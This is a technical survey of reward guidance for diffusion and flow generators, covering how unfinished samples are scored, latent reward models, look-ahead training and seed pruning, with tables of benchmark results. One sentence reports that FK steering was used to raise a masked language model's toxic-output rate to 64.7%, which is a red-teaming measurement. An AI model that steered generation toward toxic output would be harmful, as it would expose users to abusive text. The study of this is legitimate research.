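A biased score can still be useful if it helps a sampler choose between candidates. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* tests this with a method called SVDD. At each step, the generator draws several possible next states (20 for images, 10 for molecules, DNA and RNA), scores them, and by default keeps the highest-scoring one. One version scores the predicted clean sample with the reward model. Another uses a network trained to predict the final reward from the unfinished state. The table gives median rewards for five of the tasks, where best-of-N used roughly the same computing time as SVDD. Higher is better in every row.

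| Task | Unguided | Best-of-N | SVDD, learned values | SVDD, predicted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image aesthetics | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
| Image compressibility | −101.4 | −71.2 | −54.3 | −51.1 |
| Molecule binding (parp1) | 7.15 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| DNA enhancer activity | 0.12 | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.35 |
| RNA ribosome load | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

The untrained shortcut did better on images, DNA and RNA, while learned values did better on molecule binding. In principle, a learned value avoids the Jensen gap, but only if training succeeds, and on image aesthetics it barely improved on the unguided model. The shortcut's lead over best-of-N on that task was also tiny. DPS, which uses the gradient of the same kind of prediction, scored 5.61 on it, no better than the unguided model.

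Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, which advances several images in parallel and copies the promising ones, also requires choosing how to score an unfinished sample. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes three options: apply the reward to the predicted clean sample, average exponentiated rewards over many sampled completions, or train a model to produce the score. The paper says a sampler would ideally have access to the whole distribution of possible final rewards. It could then favor a high average where the rewards vary little, or a high 10th percentile to guard against bad results. A single predicted image doesn't show how much the possible outcomes differ.

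For images they chose the predicted clean sample. Four images went through 100 denoising steps, with selection every 20 steps by ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The weights favored the highest score an image had reached so far. Weighting by the latest gain works against images that reach the maximum score early, since they can't improve further, but favoring the highest score can leave less variety among the images. GenEval accuracy came out as follows:

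| Generator | One image | Best of 4 | FK steering with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 44.1% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 44.8% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.0% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| SDXL | 55.7% | 63.5% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from generating four images and scoring the finished ones. Scoring unfinished images added a modest 0.3 to 2.2 points, and this gain was consistent across all four generators.

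FK steering also has a safeguard against bad intermediate scores. It computes the final weight from the true reward of the finished sample, and sets it so that the weights along a path multiply to exp(λ·r(x₀)), where λ is the steering strength. With enough parallel samples, the output therefore follows the reward-tilted distribution regardless of the intermediate scores. But if there are only four, the final weight can't recover a good candidate that was dropped early.

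### How much look-ahead training needs

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically correct its intermediate scores in this way, and two papers that use them for credit assignment tested how many look-ahead steps they require. Deng and colleagues scored each latent after one ODE step, two ODE steps or all the remaining ones, using PickScore, another model of human preferences. One-step scores produced worse results than Flow-GRPO, which uses only the final reward. More steps gave better results, and the full look-ahead was worth its cost even when they compared runs by GPU time:

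| ODE steps per look-ahead | GPU hours per 20 training steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 |
| All remaining | 19 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the failure of one-step scores to the fact that reward models were not trained on poorly denoised images. This failure means that a dense reward can be worse than a sparse one if the dense reward is inaccurate enough.

Savani and colleagues' results are less clear. They report in the main text that one to three steps gave noisy scores that weakened training, that five worked well, and that six to ten brought negligible improvement. But in their appendix's direct comparison of two, five and eight steps, the model learned about equally fast and reached similar rewards with all three. They kept five as the default. Their experiments don't contradict the failure of one-step scores, but they don't settle whether more than two steps are needed.

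Savani and colleagues start look-aheads from every latent in a ten-step run, which adds 50 denoising steps per image, though a GPU can process many of them in parallel. With PickScore as the reward, a training iteration took 24.4 seconds, compared with 13.7 for Flow-GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model as the reward, it took 136.1 seconds, including 114.6 for reward evaluation, compared with 56.0 for Flow-GRPO. When the reward model is large, the number of images to score can therefore affect iteration time more than the number of look-ahead steps. The method still reached its target rewards in less total time because training needed fewer iterations.

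### Reconstruction from known noise

Training can avoid the blur in another way if it starts from a finished image. The trainer adds a known noise ε to the image x₀ and gets x_t. Subtracting the known noise would recover x₀ exactly, but then the network would play no part and couldn't learn from the reward. The trainer can instead let the network's noise estimate ε̂ account for a small share d of the noise and use the known noise for the rest:

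x̂₀ = (x_t − d·ε̂ − (t − d)·ε) / (1 − t)

The network's error now has weight d/(1 − t) instead of t/(1 − t). In the two-point example, suppose x₀ is +1 and ε is 0, so x_t is 0.2 at t = 0.8. The network's noise estimate is about 0.23. With d = 0.1, the reconstruction is 0.88, compared with 0.06 for the ordinary prediction.

Direct-Align, the method in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), relies mainly on known noise to reconstruct the image. The reconstructions show the image's coarse structure even within the first 5% of timesteps, where noise is strongest, and are nearly indistinguishable from the original at 25%. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) adopt the idea because one-step predictions are often inaccurate at high noise,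 and they report that it gives a stable reward signal at all noise levels. However, their printed formula removes only the network's predicted noise, and that alone gives the ordinary one-step estimate.

When a reconstruction uses the known noise, its score measures the image the trainer started from, so it can't be used to judge the noisy state. The same x_t = 0.2 also arises from x₀ = −1 with ε = 0.5, and the reconstruction is then −0.87 instead of 0.88. During generation there is no starting image, so a sampler can't use this method to decide which latent to keep.

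### Predictions made of tokens

In a masked language model, the counterpart of a blurry image is a mixture of possible tokens at each masked position. A reward model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A guidance method can average the embeddings of the possible tokens, weighted by the generator's probabilities. This lets gradients flow from the reward back to the probabilities, but the average may lie far from the embedding of any real token.

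Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, call this distance the vocabulary error. An earlier method, APS, avoids it by drawing a real token and scoring that. The reward model then receives valid text, but APS computes the gradient at the drawn token's embedding and applies it to the average embedding. Tejaswi and colleagues measure this mismatch by the distance between the two embeddings. The mismatch and the vocabulary error both tend to grow as the generator becomes less certain.

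Their method, EntRGi, blends the two inputs at each masked position:

input = (1 − w)·average embedding + w·drawn token's embedding, with w = H/log K

H is the entropy of the generator's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, and K is the vocabulary size. Where the generator is confident, w is near 0, and the average is already close to a real token. Where it is very uncertain, w approaches 1, and the reward model receives mostly a real token. EntRGi outperformed APS in tests with language models of 7 billion parameters or more. However, the scaling by log K has a weakness. If the generator splits its probability equally between two words from a vocabulary of 100,000, w is only about 0.06, so the reward model still receives almost exactly the average of the two.

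Methods that don't need gradients can fill every mask with a sampled token and score the resulting text. But the network gives a separate distribution for each position, and sampling each position independently ignores how the tokens depend on one another. Suppose a model should complete "72 − [mask] + [mask] = 13" and gives equal probability to two pairs, (68, 9) and (60, 1). Independent sampling produces a mismatched pair, such as (68, 1), half the time.

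*How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion* (Christie, Moss and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of drawing masked tokens independently, using artificial sequences that imitate problems in protein design. Some tokens may never follow certain others, and a valid sequence earns a reward between 0 and 1 for containing particular patterns. The rules are simple enough to compute every probability exactly, so the results don't depend on errors in a trained network. Independent draws produced forbidden pairs more often when the sequence contained more masks. Draws that respected the dependencies between tokens were always valid.

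They then ran FK steering with 16 parallel sequences of 128 tokens. When they scored invalid sequences as 0 or minus infinity, or left them out, those sequences carried no information about the reward, and steering with independent draws did about as well as best-of-16 or worse. Steering with dependent draws did much better. Independent draws also worked well when invalid sequences received the pattern score they would have earned if valid. Many scientific problems have no such score, because an experiment on an invalid sequence fails.

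This may explain why completions that take little compute have worked for some text tasks. Singhal and colleagues used FK steering to probe a masked language model for harmful output and raised the rate of toxic text from 0.3% to 64.7% with eight parallel samples. Christie and colleagues suggest that a single swear word can reveal toxicity even if the rest of the completion is ungrammatical. But a reward for a correct calculation depends on the tokens fitting together, so an independent completion can give a promising state a low reward.

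Dependent draws from a trained model require several passes through the network. Christie and colleagues propose making these draws with faster methods, or not scoring heavily masked sequences. A search could instead mask and refill a small part of a good finished sequence, which leaves few gaps to fill before each score.

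## Reward models that read noisy states directly

A reward model trained on noisy latents can score an intermediate state without first predicting a clean sample. Most models of this kind reuse the network of an image or video generator, which already takes a noisy latent, its noise level and the prompt as input. They also don't need to decode the latent into pixels. However, they have no obvious source of labels. People can rank two finished images but not two noisy latents, so the label for a noisy state has to come from a finished sample, and the meaning of the score depends on how that label is assigned.

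### From SPO to the Latent Reward Model

Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to rank intermediate states individually. Its reward model, an adapted version of PickScore, receives the noise level and the predicted clean sample, decoded into pixels. According to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025), SPO collected training pairs only up to t = 0.75 because its reward model was inaccurate at higher noise. (Diffusion models of this generation count timesteps from 0 to 1,000, and dividing by 1,000 gives t. At the same t, they don't contain exactly the same amount of noise as flow models.)

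The same paper proposes the Latent Reward Model (LRM), built from the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. LRM feeds the noisy latent and the prompt into the generator's denoising network and averages the network's internal features over all image positions. It repeats this with an empty prompt and amplifies the difference between the two results, which gives more weight to features related to the text. The score is the similarity between the resulting image features and the prompt's features.

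LRM learns from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image pairs in which a person chose the better image. For each pair, training picks a random noise level, adds that much noise to both images and keeps the person's choice as the label. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) uses LRM to train a generator. At each step, the sampler draws four candidate next states from the same current state, and LRM scores them. If the highest and lowest scores are far enough apart, the states with those scores become a training pair. The loss, taken from direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the higher-scoring state more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, relative to a fixed copy of the original generator. The table compares LPO with SPO and Diffusion-DPO, which applies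 the human label of a finished image to every step.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | PickScore | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.6% | 20.56 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 43.8% | 20.99 | 240 |
| SPO | 40.5% | 21.22 | 80 |
| LPO | 48.4% | 21.69 | 23 |

Most of LPO's benefit came from high noise. It reached 48.3% on GenEval when training pairs came only from t = 0.75 to 0.95, but 40.1% when they came only from t = 0 to 0.2, which is worse than the original generator. Part of the difference may be because fewer pairs passed the threshold at low noise. Still, LRM's scores evidently carry useful information at noise levels where SPO collected no pairs.

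However, LRM works only in its own latent space. An LRM built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 helped raise the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same latent space, from 48.6% to 56.0%. When the same LRM was used with SDXL, which has a different latent space, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.9%.

### What an inherited label means

LRM's labels rest on the assumption that the better of two images remains better after both receive the same amount of noise. The LRM paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail. An image may win on fine details despite matching the prompt less well, and noise hides fine details first. Such trade-offs are common in Pick-a-Pic, where nearly half of the winning images have a lower aesthetic score than the losing image, and over 70% score lower on aesthetics, prompt match, or both.

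The paper therefore keeps only pairs whose winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser by two measures and scores no more than 0.5 points below it in aesthetics. About a third of the pairs remain. LPO reached 48.4% on GenEval with this filter and 45.7% without it. A stricter filter that allowed no aesthetic deficit produced images with higher aesthetic scores but a GenEval accuracy of only 45.8%, so the filter also affects which preferences the reward model learns.

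Filtering can't change the fact that a single noisy state can fit both good and bad images. In the earlier example, a state of 0.2 at t = 0.8 can come from a finished sample of +1 or of −1. If +1 is good (reward 1) and −1 is bad (reward 0), identical states get opposite labels from their finished samples.

No reward model can predict these labels individually. A model trained with squared error does best by predicting their average, 0.53, which is the value of the state.

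A reward model that trains on pairs learns a slightly different quantity. If the two samples receive separate noise, as they do in LRM, the best possible Bradley–Terry score in this example is the logarithm of the odds that the state came from the good sample:

s(x_t) = 2(1 − t)·x_t / t²

For x_t = 0.2 at t = 0.8, this is 0.125, which corresponds to the same probability of 0.53. At any one noise level, the score ranks states in the same order as their values. But the score isn't an expected reward, so its change from one step to the next need not average zero, whereas a true contribution does.

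Even this ideal score picks the right member of a pair only 92% of the time at t = 0.5, 64% at t = 0.8 and 56% at t = 0.9. Real latents are easier to judge because they contain many thousands of numbers, and the score can combine evidence from many of them. If sixteen numbers were all +1 in the good sample and all −1 in the bad one, the ideal score would be right for 92% of pairs even at t = 0.8. A reward model can therefore still detect qualities that affect large parts of an image, such as its layout, at noise levels that hide a badly drawn hand.

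Accuracy also depends on whether both members of a pair receive the same noise. DiNa-LRM and Latent Reward Registers, both described below, train on pairs with shared noise. In the one-number example, sharing noise puts the good state exactly 0.4 above the bad one at t = 0.8, so any score that rises with x_t ranks every pair correctly. When two sampling runs start from different noise, the gap varies, so accuracy on pairs with shared noise can overstate how well a reward model would compare states from separate runs.

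The alternative is to take states from real sampling runs and label each one with the score of the finished sample, as learned critics in reinforcement learning typically do. Like value, the average of these labels depends on the sampler:

| Source of the states | Labels at x_t = 0.2, t = 0.8 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Finished samples with added noise | 53% good | 0.53 |
| Runs of an SDE that exactly reverses the noising | 53% good | 0.53 |
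| Runs of an ODE | all good | 1 |

Labels from ODE runs therefore never conflict, whereas inherited labels average over outcomes that the ODE can't reach from the labelled state. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of preference training for flow models, arguing that fresh noise adds unnecessary variance and can produce states that don't match the generator's actual path. They propose recording the noise from which each image started. In the example, the ODE leads from positive noise to +1 and from negative noise to −1, so mixing each sample with its own starting noise never produces the same state with two different labels.

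However, preference datasets typically store only the finished images, so adding noise to them is the practical choice. LRM and the four models below all do this. They learn an average over the finished samples in their training data, which may come from generators other than the one whose states they later score.

### Four later designs

Zhang, Yang and colleagues built their Diffusion-based Reward Model (*DRM*) from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They removed its last three layers, added a small output network and trained all the weights on 1.4 million human-ranked pairs, again with random noise levels and the Bradley–Terry loss. To test whether pretraining helps, they also trained the same architecture from random weights. On HPDv3, a benchmark of human-ranked image pairs, the pretrained version picked the image people preferred in 71.9% of pairs after one pass through the training data.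 The version trained from random weights reached 59.3% after one pass and 63.0% after three.

DRM's scores can replace the single final reward in GRPO. Step-GRPO does this by drawing several next states from one current state and computing their advantages directly from DRM's scores. Training with Step-GRPO raised the generator's score on HPSv3, a model of human preferences, from 8.95 to 10.28. Ordinary GRPO, with DRM scoring only finished images, reached 10.07.

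Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, also keep the human label at every noise level, but their model, DiNa-LRM, treats it as less certain when there is more noise. For scores r_A and r_B, the probability of a preference is

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2σ²(t))), with σ²(t) = 2t² + 0.01

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A score gap of 1 means a probability of 99% at t = 0.2 but only 73% at t = 0.8. This is meant to keep uninformative comparisons at high noise from destabilizing training. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 71.5%, compared with 70.7% when the assumed uncertainty was the same at every noise level. The gain is small, and Liu and colleagues set the growth of the uncertainty by hand instead of estimating it from how often noisy labels conflict.

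*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan et al., 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and adds 32 tokens, called registers, which collect information from the image and text tokens in the generator's early layers. The image and text tokens receive nothing back from the registers, so the generator's output stays the same. Small output networks then turn the registers into scores.

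The labels for the registers come from other reward models, HPSv3 and ImageReward, instead of people. These models rank four finished images for each of about 30,000 prompts, and the noisy versions of each image are given the same rank. This is less expensive than human labeling, but it passes on any errors those reward models make. Feng and colleagues note that the resulting score preserves a ranking and is not a calibrated estimate of the reward.

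The gradient of a register score can also steer sampling. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this steering raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70, and about 80% of the gain remained when steering was active only above t = 0.8. A control that pushed the latent equally hard in the direction of ordinary text guidance reached 8.50, so the size of the push can't explain the improvement. Because HPSv3 also supplied the labels, its score mainly measures how well the registers reproduce HPSv3's ratings, but ImageReward and two measures of image quality rose as well.

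*Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to video. Its model, PRISM, reads the first 12 layers of an unchanged video generator and adds only about 22 million trainable parameters. Annotators compared videos on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and Wu and colleagues discarded every pair in which these criteria favored different videos, leaving about 26,000 pairs for training. This removes the kind of trade-off that made LRM's inherited labels unreliable, but the paper's test set, VLRM-Bench, also excludes such pairs, so it doesn't measure how PRISM handles them.

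Keeping the generator's weights fixed seems to help when data is scarce. When Wu and colleagues retrained the whole network, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.4% on VLRM-Bench but fell from 72.9% to 63.2% on an outside benchmark. DiNa-LRM, which had about 800,000 pairs, gained roughly one point on average from lightly adjusting the generator's weights.

### Accuracy by noise level

The usual test shows a reward model two images for the same prompt and counts how often it gives the higher score to the one people preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. Feng and colleagues ran this test on 54,170 pairs from four benchmarks. The models that read latents received noisy versions at t = 0.8, and the others received the clean images.

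| Reward model | Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | clean images | 74.8% |
| PickScore | clean images | 69.5% |
| ImageReward | clean images | 65.3% |
| Registers on FLUX.1-dev | t = 0.8 | 70.0% |
| Registers on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | t = 0.8 | 68.3% |
| DiNa-LRM on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | t = 0.8 | 66.5% |
| LRM on SDXL | t = 0.8 | 58.0% |
| LRM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | t = 0.8 | 56.4% |

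Averaged over four benchmarks, the registers' scores with FLUX.1-dev at t = 0.8 matched human preferences about as often as PickScore's did on clean images, and about five percentage points less often than HPSv3's. Accuracy ranged from 81.2% on HPDv2 to 63.0% on GenAI-Bench. If the two images in each test pair share the same noise, as in training, accuracy would probably be lower on states from separate runs. Noise alone does not explain LRM's poor result, because both versions of LRM averaged only about 62% even under easier conditions in tests by Liu and colleagues on the same benchmarks.

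Feng and colleagues also compared the registers' rankings of 800 noisy images with the corresponding clean-image models' rankings of the finished versions. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.76 and 0.83 and changed little between t = 0.2 and t = 0.8. If the 800 images come from many prompts, some of the agreement may arise because certain prompts lead to higher scores, so the registers may still not choose well among images for one prompt.

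DiNa-LRM's choice between two images rarely depends on the particular noise added. Liu and colleagues added noise to 1,000 pairs ten times each and measured how often the model's choice differed from its own majority choice. This happened in an average of 6.3% of draws at t = 0.8, compared with 0.3% at t = 0.01. These rates measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a model that always picked the wrong image would have a rate of zero. The scores of individual images were less stable, with a standard deviation of about 0.47 at t = 0.8, compared with an average gap of 1.41 between the two images in a pair. The choices may have changed so rarely partly because both images shared the same noise, which can raise or lower their scores together.

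On HPDv3, DRM's accuracy on preference pairs fell only slightly between t = 0 (74.0%) and t = 0.5 (73.0%), then dropped to 65.1% at t = 0.75. PRISM's accuracy held up at higher noise levels, as the next table shows for pairs with a clear human preference on VideoGen-RewardBench, an external video benchmark. PRISM used the 14-billion-parameter version of the generator Wan2.1, while UnifiedReward and VideoReward are vision-language models that score pixels.

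| t | PRISM | UnifiedReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 77.4% | 72.4% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 75.8% | 67.8% |
| 0.3 | 76.4% | 63.7% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| 0.7 | 74.8% | 49.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.9 | 72.6% | 50.2% | 51.8% |
| 0.95 | 69.9% | 50.3% | 51.7% |
| 0.99 | 60.4% | 49.9% | 50.6% |

PRISM did slightly better with a little noise than with none. LRM and DiNa-LRM show the same pattern, probably because the networks they reuse were trained on noisy inputs. The pixel models fell to chance by t = 0.5, but they were scoring noisy latents decoded straight into pixels. A fairer baseline would give them the predicted clean video. Wu and colleagues argue that this prediction requires extra computation, although a sampler already has the velocity needed to make it in one step. The table therefore shows that PRISM tolerates noise, but not that it outperforms models that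 score the predicted clean video.

Wu and colleagues also used PRISM on states from real runs. A generator started five videos per prompt, PRISM chose one partway through the 50 steps, and only that one was finished. VBench, a benchmark for generated video, scored the results. On the generator CogVideoX-2B, choosing after the first step improved the score by 0.25 points, no better than choosing at random (0.28). Choosing after ten steps improved it by 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the best pixel model, which needed all five videos to be finished. On a small version of Wan2.1, choosing with the 14-billion-parameter PRISM after one step improved the score by 0.77, compared with 0.36 for random choice. This suggests that a reward model can learn from noised videos and still be useful in real runs. But Wu and colleagues caution that differences of about 0.3 points can be due to chance.

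### When the order of two states changes

Labels from real runs can also mislead. D3PO, a training method from 2024, generates two images for a prompt, compares them and applies the result to every pair of states along the two runs. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that the earlier states may not rank in the same order as the final images. They judge a noisy state by its value instead, because the run could have continued from that state to a different image.

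In the one-number example at t = 0.8, a state at 0.2 has a value of 0.53 and a state at −0.2 has a value of 0.47. If an SDE that exactly reverses the noising completes both, their final rewards differ about half the time. In 44% of those cases, the lower-value state gets the higher reward, and D3PO would train the generator to prefer it. Averaged over enough runs, the labels still favor the higher-value state, but only slightly.

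Training on a correctly ranked pair of states can still favor the worse sample if the two states come from different runs. Ren and colleagues find that part of the gradient of D3PO's loss depends on the difference between the states before the step. When the network responds similarly to both earlier states, this part points toward the less preferred sample. Their method, TailorPO, avoids the problem by drawing both next states from the same current state. It ranks them by an estimate of their expected reward, trains on the pair and continues from the better one. Ren and colleagues report higher reward scores than with SPO and other preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

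SPO, LPO and Step-GRPO also compare next states drawn from the same current state, which is harder than the benchmark task. A benchmark pair consists of two different finished images, whereas these states differ only by the noise of a single step. In the example, the finished samples have rewards of 0 and 1, but two neighboring states at 0.1 and 0.5 have values of 0.52 and 0.58 at t = 0.8. LPO's threshold removes pairs with similar scores, but those scores may be wrong. The registers' 70.0% accuracy at t = 0.8 therefore doesn't measure how often they would pick the better of two possible next steps.

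*Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Xian et al., 2026) raises a different objection, that the ranking of two runs can depend on the timestep at which the reward model compares them. Xian and colleagues build their reward model from the complete generator with added learnable tokens. To keep it reliable on noisy inputs, they also add the generator's score function, the gradient of the log-density, to its preference output. Their training method samples with an SDE and evaluates runs at several timesteps to detect inconsistent rankings and avoid selecting the wrong run. They report improvements for images and video.

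DiNa-LRM offers some support for combining timesteps. Its average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.5% when it read each image at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 instead of only at t = 0.4. But this works because the images are finished and can be noised to any level, whereas a run at t = 0.8 hasn't yet produced any less noisy states.

A change in how two runs are ranked isn't always a mistake. Under an SDE sampler, fresh noise can turn the better run into the worse one, whereas under an ODE sampler the value of a run never changes, so at least one of two conflicting rankings is wrong. Discarding every inconsistent pair would remove some errors, but also some of the steps that changed the outcome most.

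## How well early scores rank finished samples

An early score helps a sampler choose among unfinished samples only if it ranks them in nearly the same order as the final score. The sampler always chooses among samples for one prompt, so the test should also compare samples for one prompt. A researcher starts several images from different noise, scores them early, finishes them all and compares the early and final rankings. Many published correlations instead pool images from hundreds of prompts. A pooled correlation can be high even if the early score doesn't predict which image for a given prompt will turn out best.

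### Within-prompt and pooled correlation

Suppose a generator makes four images of an apple, which is easy, and four of five zebras on bicycles, which is hard. A reward model scores every image early in sampling and again at the end:

| Image | Zebras, early | Zebras, final | Apple, early | Apple, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
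| 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 12 |

Within each prompt, the early score ranks images no better than chance. It orders three of the six pairs of zebra images correctly and three wrongly, and does the same for the apples. Image 4 has the highest early score for both prompts, and its final scores of 3 and 12 total 15, the same as the average total from picking one image per prompt at random. Yet over all eight images, the Pearson correlation between early and final scores (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 for none) is 0.95, because both scores are much higher for apples than for zebras.

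If differences between prompts make up the same share b of the variance in both scores, the pooled correlation is

r_pooled = b·r_between + (1 − b)·r_within

Here r_between compares the prompts' average scores, and r_within compares the images' scores after subtracting their prompt's average. In the example, b is 0.95, r_between is 1 and r_within is 0.

Rank correlations have the same problem. The pooled Spearman correlation in the example is 0.76, and it would exceed 0.999 with 100 prompts spaced as far apart as these two. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 0 within each prompt but 0.57 for the pooled images.

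*Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) measures how well quick previews identify the best finished image for a prompt. It compares previews made in two or three network passes with finished 50-step images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, using eight seeds (numbers that fix the starting noise) for each of 200 prompts. For every possible group of four seeds from a prompt, the shortfall is how far the finished image from the seed with the best preview falls below the best finished image in the group. The score is 1 − S/S_rand, where S is the average shortfall and S_rand is the average shortfall of a random pick. Perfect picks score 100% and random picks score 0%, as would the early scores in the table.

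### Ranking predicted clean images

Early scoring could work because generators settle an image's layout early. *CAST* (2026) measures how well the predicted clean sample matches the prompt at every step, using CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The match improves steeply during the first 10–20% of denoising and then levels off. The curve bends most sharply at about 11% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. But the curve doesn't show how well early scores predict the final ranking, because images for the same prompt could all reach the plateau at the same time and still change rank afterward.

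In *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared early rankings of samples with their final rankings. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate 20 images for each of 100 prompts, running 35 steps per image, and scored the predicted clean samples at intermediate steps with reward models trained on finished images. After seven steps, the ranking agreed only weakly with the final one.

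Part of the error was systematic. Yu and colleagues found that these reward models give higher scores to sharp detail, and that the images with the sharpest early predictions tend to be simple and cartoonish, with strong edges. An image that will end up finely detailed still looks blurry at that point and gets a low score.

Their remedy, noise-aware reward fine-tuning (NARF), trains the reward model to predict the final score from an early prediction. FLUX.1-dev generates four images for each of 5,000 prompts, and the original reward model scores the finished images. Each early prediction is labeled with the final score of its own run, and the reward model trains on these labels with a squared-error loss. NARF works on decoded images, unlike the judges that take noisy latents as input. FLUX.1-dev samples with an ODE, so later steps add no randomness to the labels.

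The next table gives Kendall's tau before and after fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues don't say how they average tau over prompts, but they designed the test to show whether a prompt's best image would survive pruning, so it in effect measures ranking within each prompt. Recall is the probability that the eventual best image is in the top part of the early ranking, averaged over cutoffs from the top 10% to the top 90%. Random ranking would give a recall of about 0.5.

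| Steps done | Tau, original | Tau, NARF | Recall, original | Recall, NARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.258 | 0.410 | 0.712 | 0.812 |
| 14 | 0.521 | 0.645 | 0.863 | 0.922 |
| 21 | 0.693 | 0.736 | 0.944 | 0.962 |

If no scores are tied, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + tau)/2. After seven steps, the original reward models ordered about 63% of pairs correctly, and the fine-tuned ones about 71%. If the scores also follow bell curves, these values of tau correspond to Pearson correlations of 0.39 and 0.60. Under the same assumption, choosing the image with the highest early score would capture 39% of the gain from choosing the best finished image with the original models, and 60% with the fine-tuned ones.

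Nearly all of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself. Yu and colleagues also made the training images more varied and gradually moved training from nearly clean to noisier predictions, but these additions raised tau after seven steps only from 0.396 to 0.410. The reward models fine-tuned on FLUX.1-dev also helped with other generators, raising tau after seven steps from 0.253 to 0.351 on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.274 to 0.361 on SDXL.

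### Pruning at equal compute

A better ranking is useful if it leads to better images for the same computation. DOG-Trim, the full method of Yu and colleagues, starts many images, drops the lower-scoring half after every seven steps, and finishes the rest. Excluding decoding and scoring, the 210 denoising steps needed to complete six images are enough to start about 15 and prune them this way.

The method also includes Repel, which pushes the internal features of parallel images apart during the first steps. Modern flow models tend to produce similar images for the same prompt, and a larger pool helps little when the images are nearly alike. The table shows the average final score when each reward model both selected the images and scored the results.

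| Method (budget of 6 images) | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.3029 | 22.61 | 0.994 |
| Best of 6 | 0.3211 | 23.26 | 1.385 |
| FK steering, SDE sampler | 0.3133 | 22.71 | 1.336 |
| FK steering adapted to prune, ODE sampler | 0.3161 | 23.19 | 1.331 |
| DOG-Trim | 0.3314 | 23.35 | 1.682 |

DOG-Trim improved ImageReward by about 0.3 over best-of-6, but PickScore by only 0.09. FK steering did worse than best-of-6, whereas Singhal and colleagues had found small gains from it on older diffusion models. FK steering needs random steps to turn copies of a promising image into different images, and FLUX.1-dev loses quality under an SDE sampler. Its SDE images scored lower than its ODE images even with three times as many steps.

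A separate comparison shows how much the better early ranking contributed. Pruning with the original reward models reached an ImageReward score of 1.582, versus 1.534 for the best existing method. Adding NARF raised the pruning score to 1.820, and adding Repel as well raised it to 1.843. For HPSv2.1, NARF alone made almost no difference (0.3338 to 0.3349), while Repel alone raised the score to 0.3409. The main constraint is therefore sometimes a lack of variety in the pool rather than inaccurate early ranking.

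*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) shows that pruning can work with an unmodified reward model. The method starts with eight seeds, keeps four after 25% of the steps and two after 50%, and finishes both. This takes as many denoising steps as generating four complete images. The method uses ImageReward to score the predicted clean samples and to select the final image.

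Guimarães and Perona report that the correlation between early and final scores rises quickly, but this is a Pearson correlation pooled over all prompts, with 32 seeds per prompt. They recognize that correlation isn't enough and also measure how often the best seed for a prompt survives pruning. When the method cuts eight seeds to four at 25% of the steps, the eventual best seed survives 80% of the time. When it cuts four to two at 50%, the best of the four survives 90% of the time. Random pruning would keep it half the time in either case. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the best of eight survives both cuts about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for random pruning. This is a rough estimate because the 90% comes from fresh groups of four, not from the survivors of the first cut.

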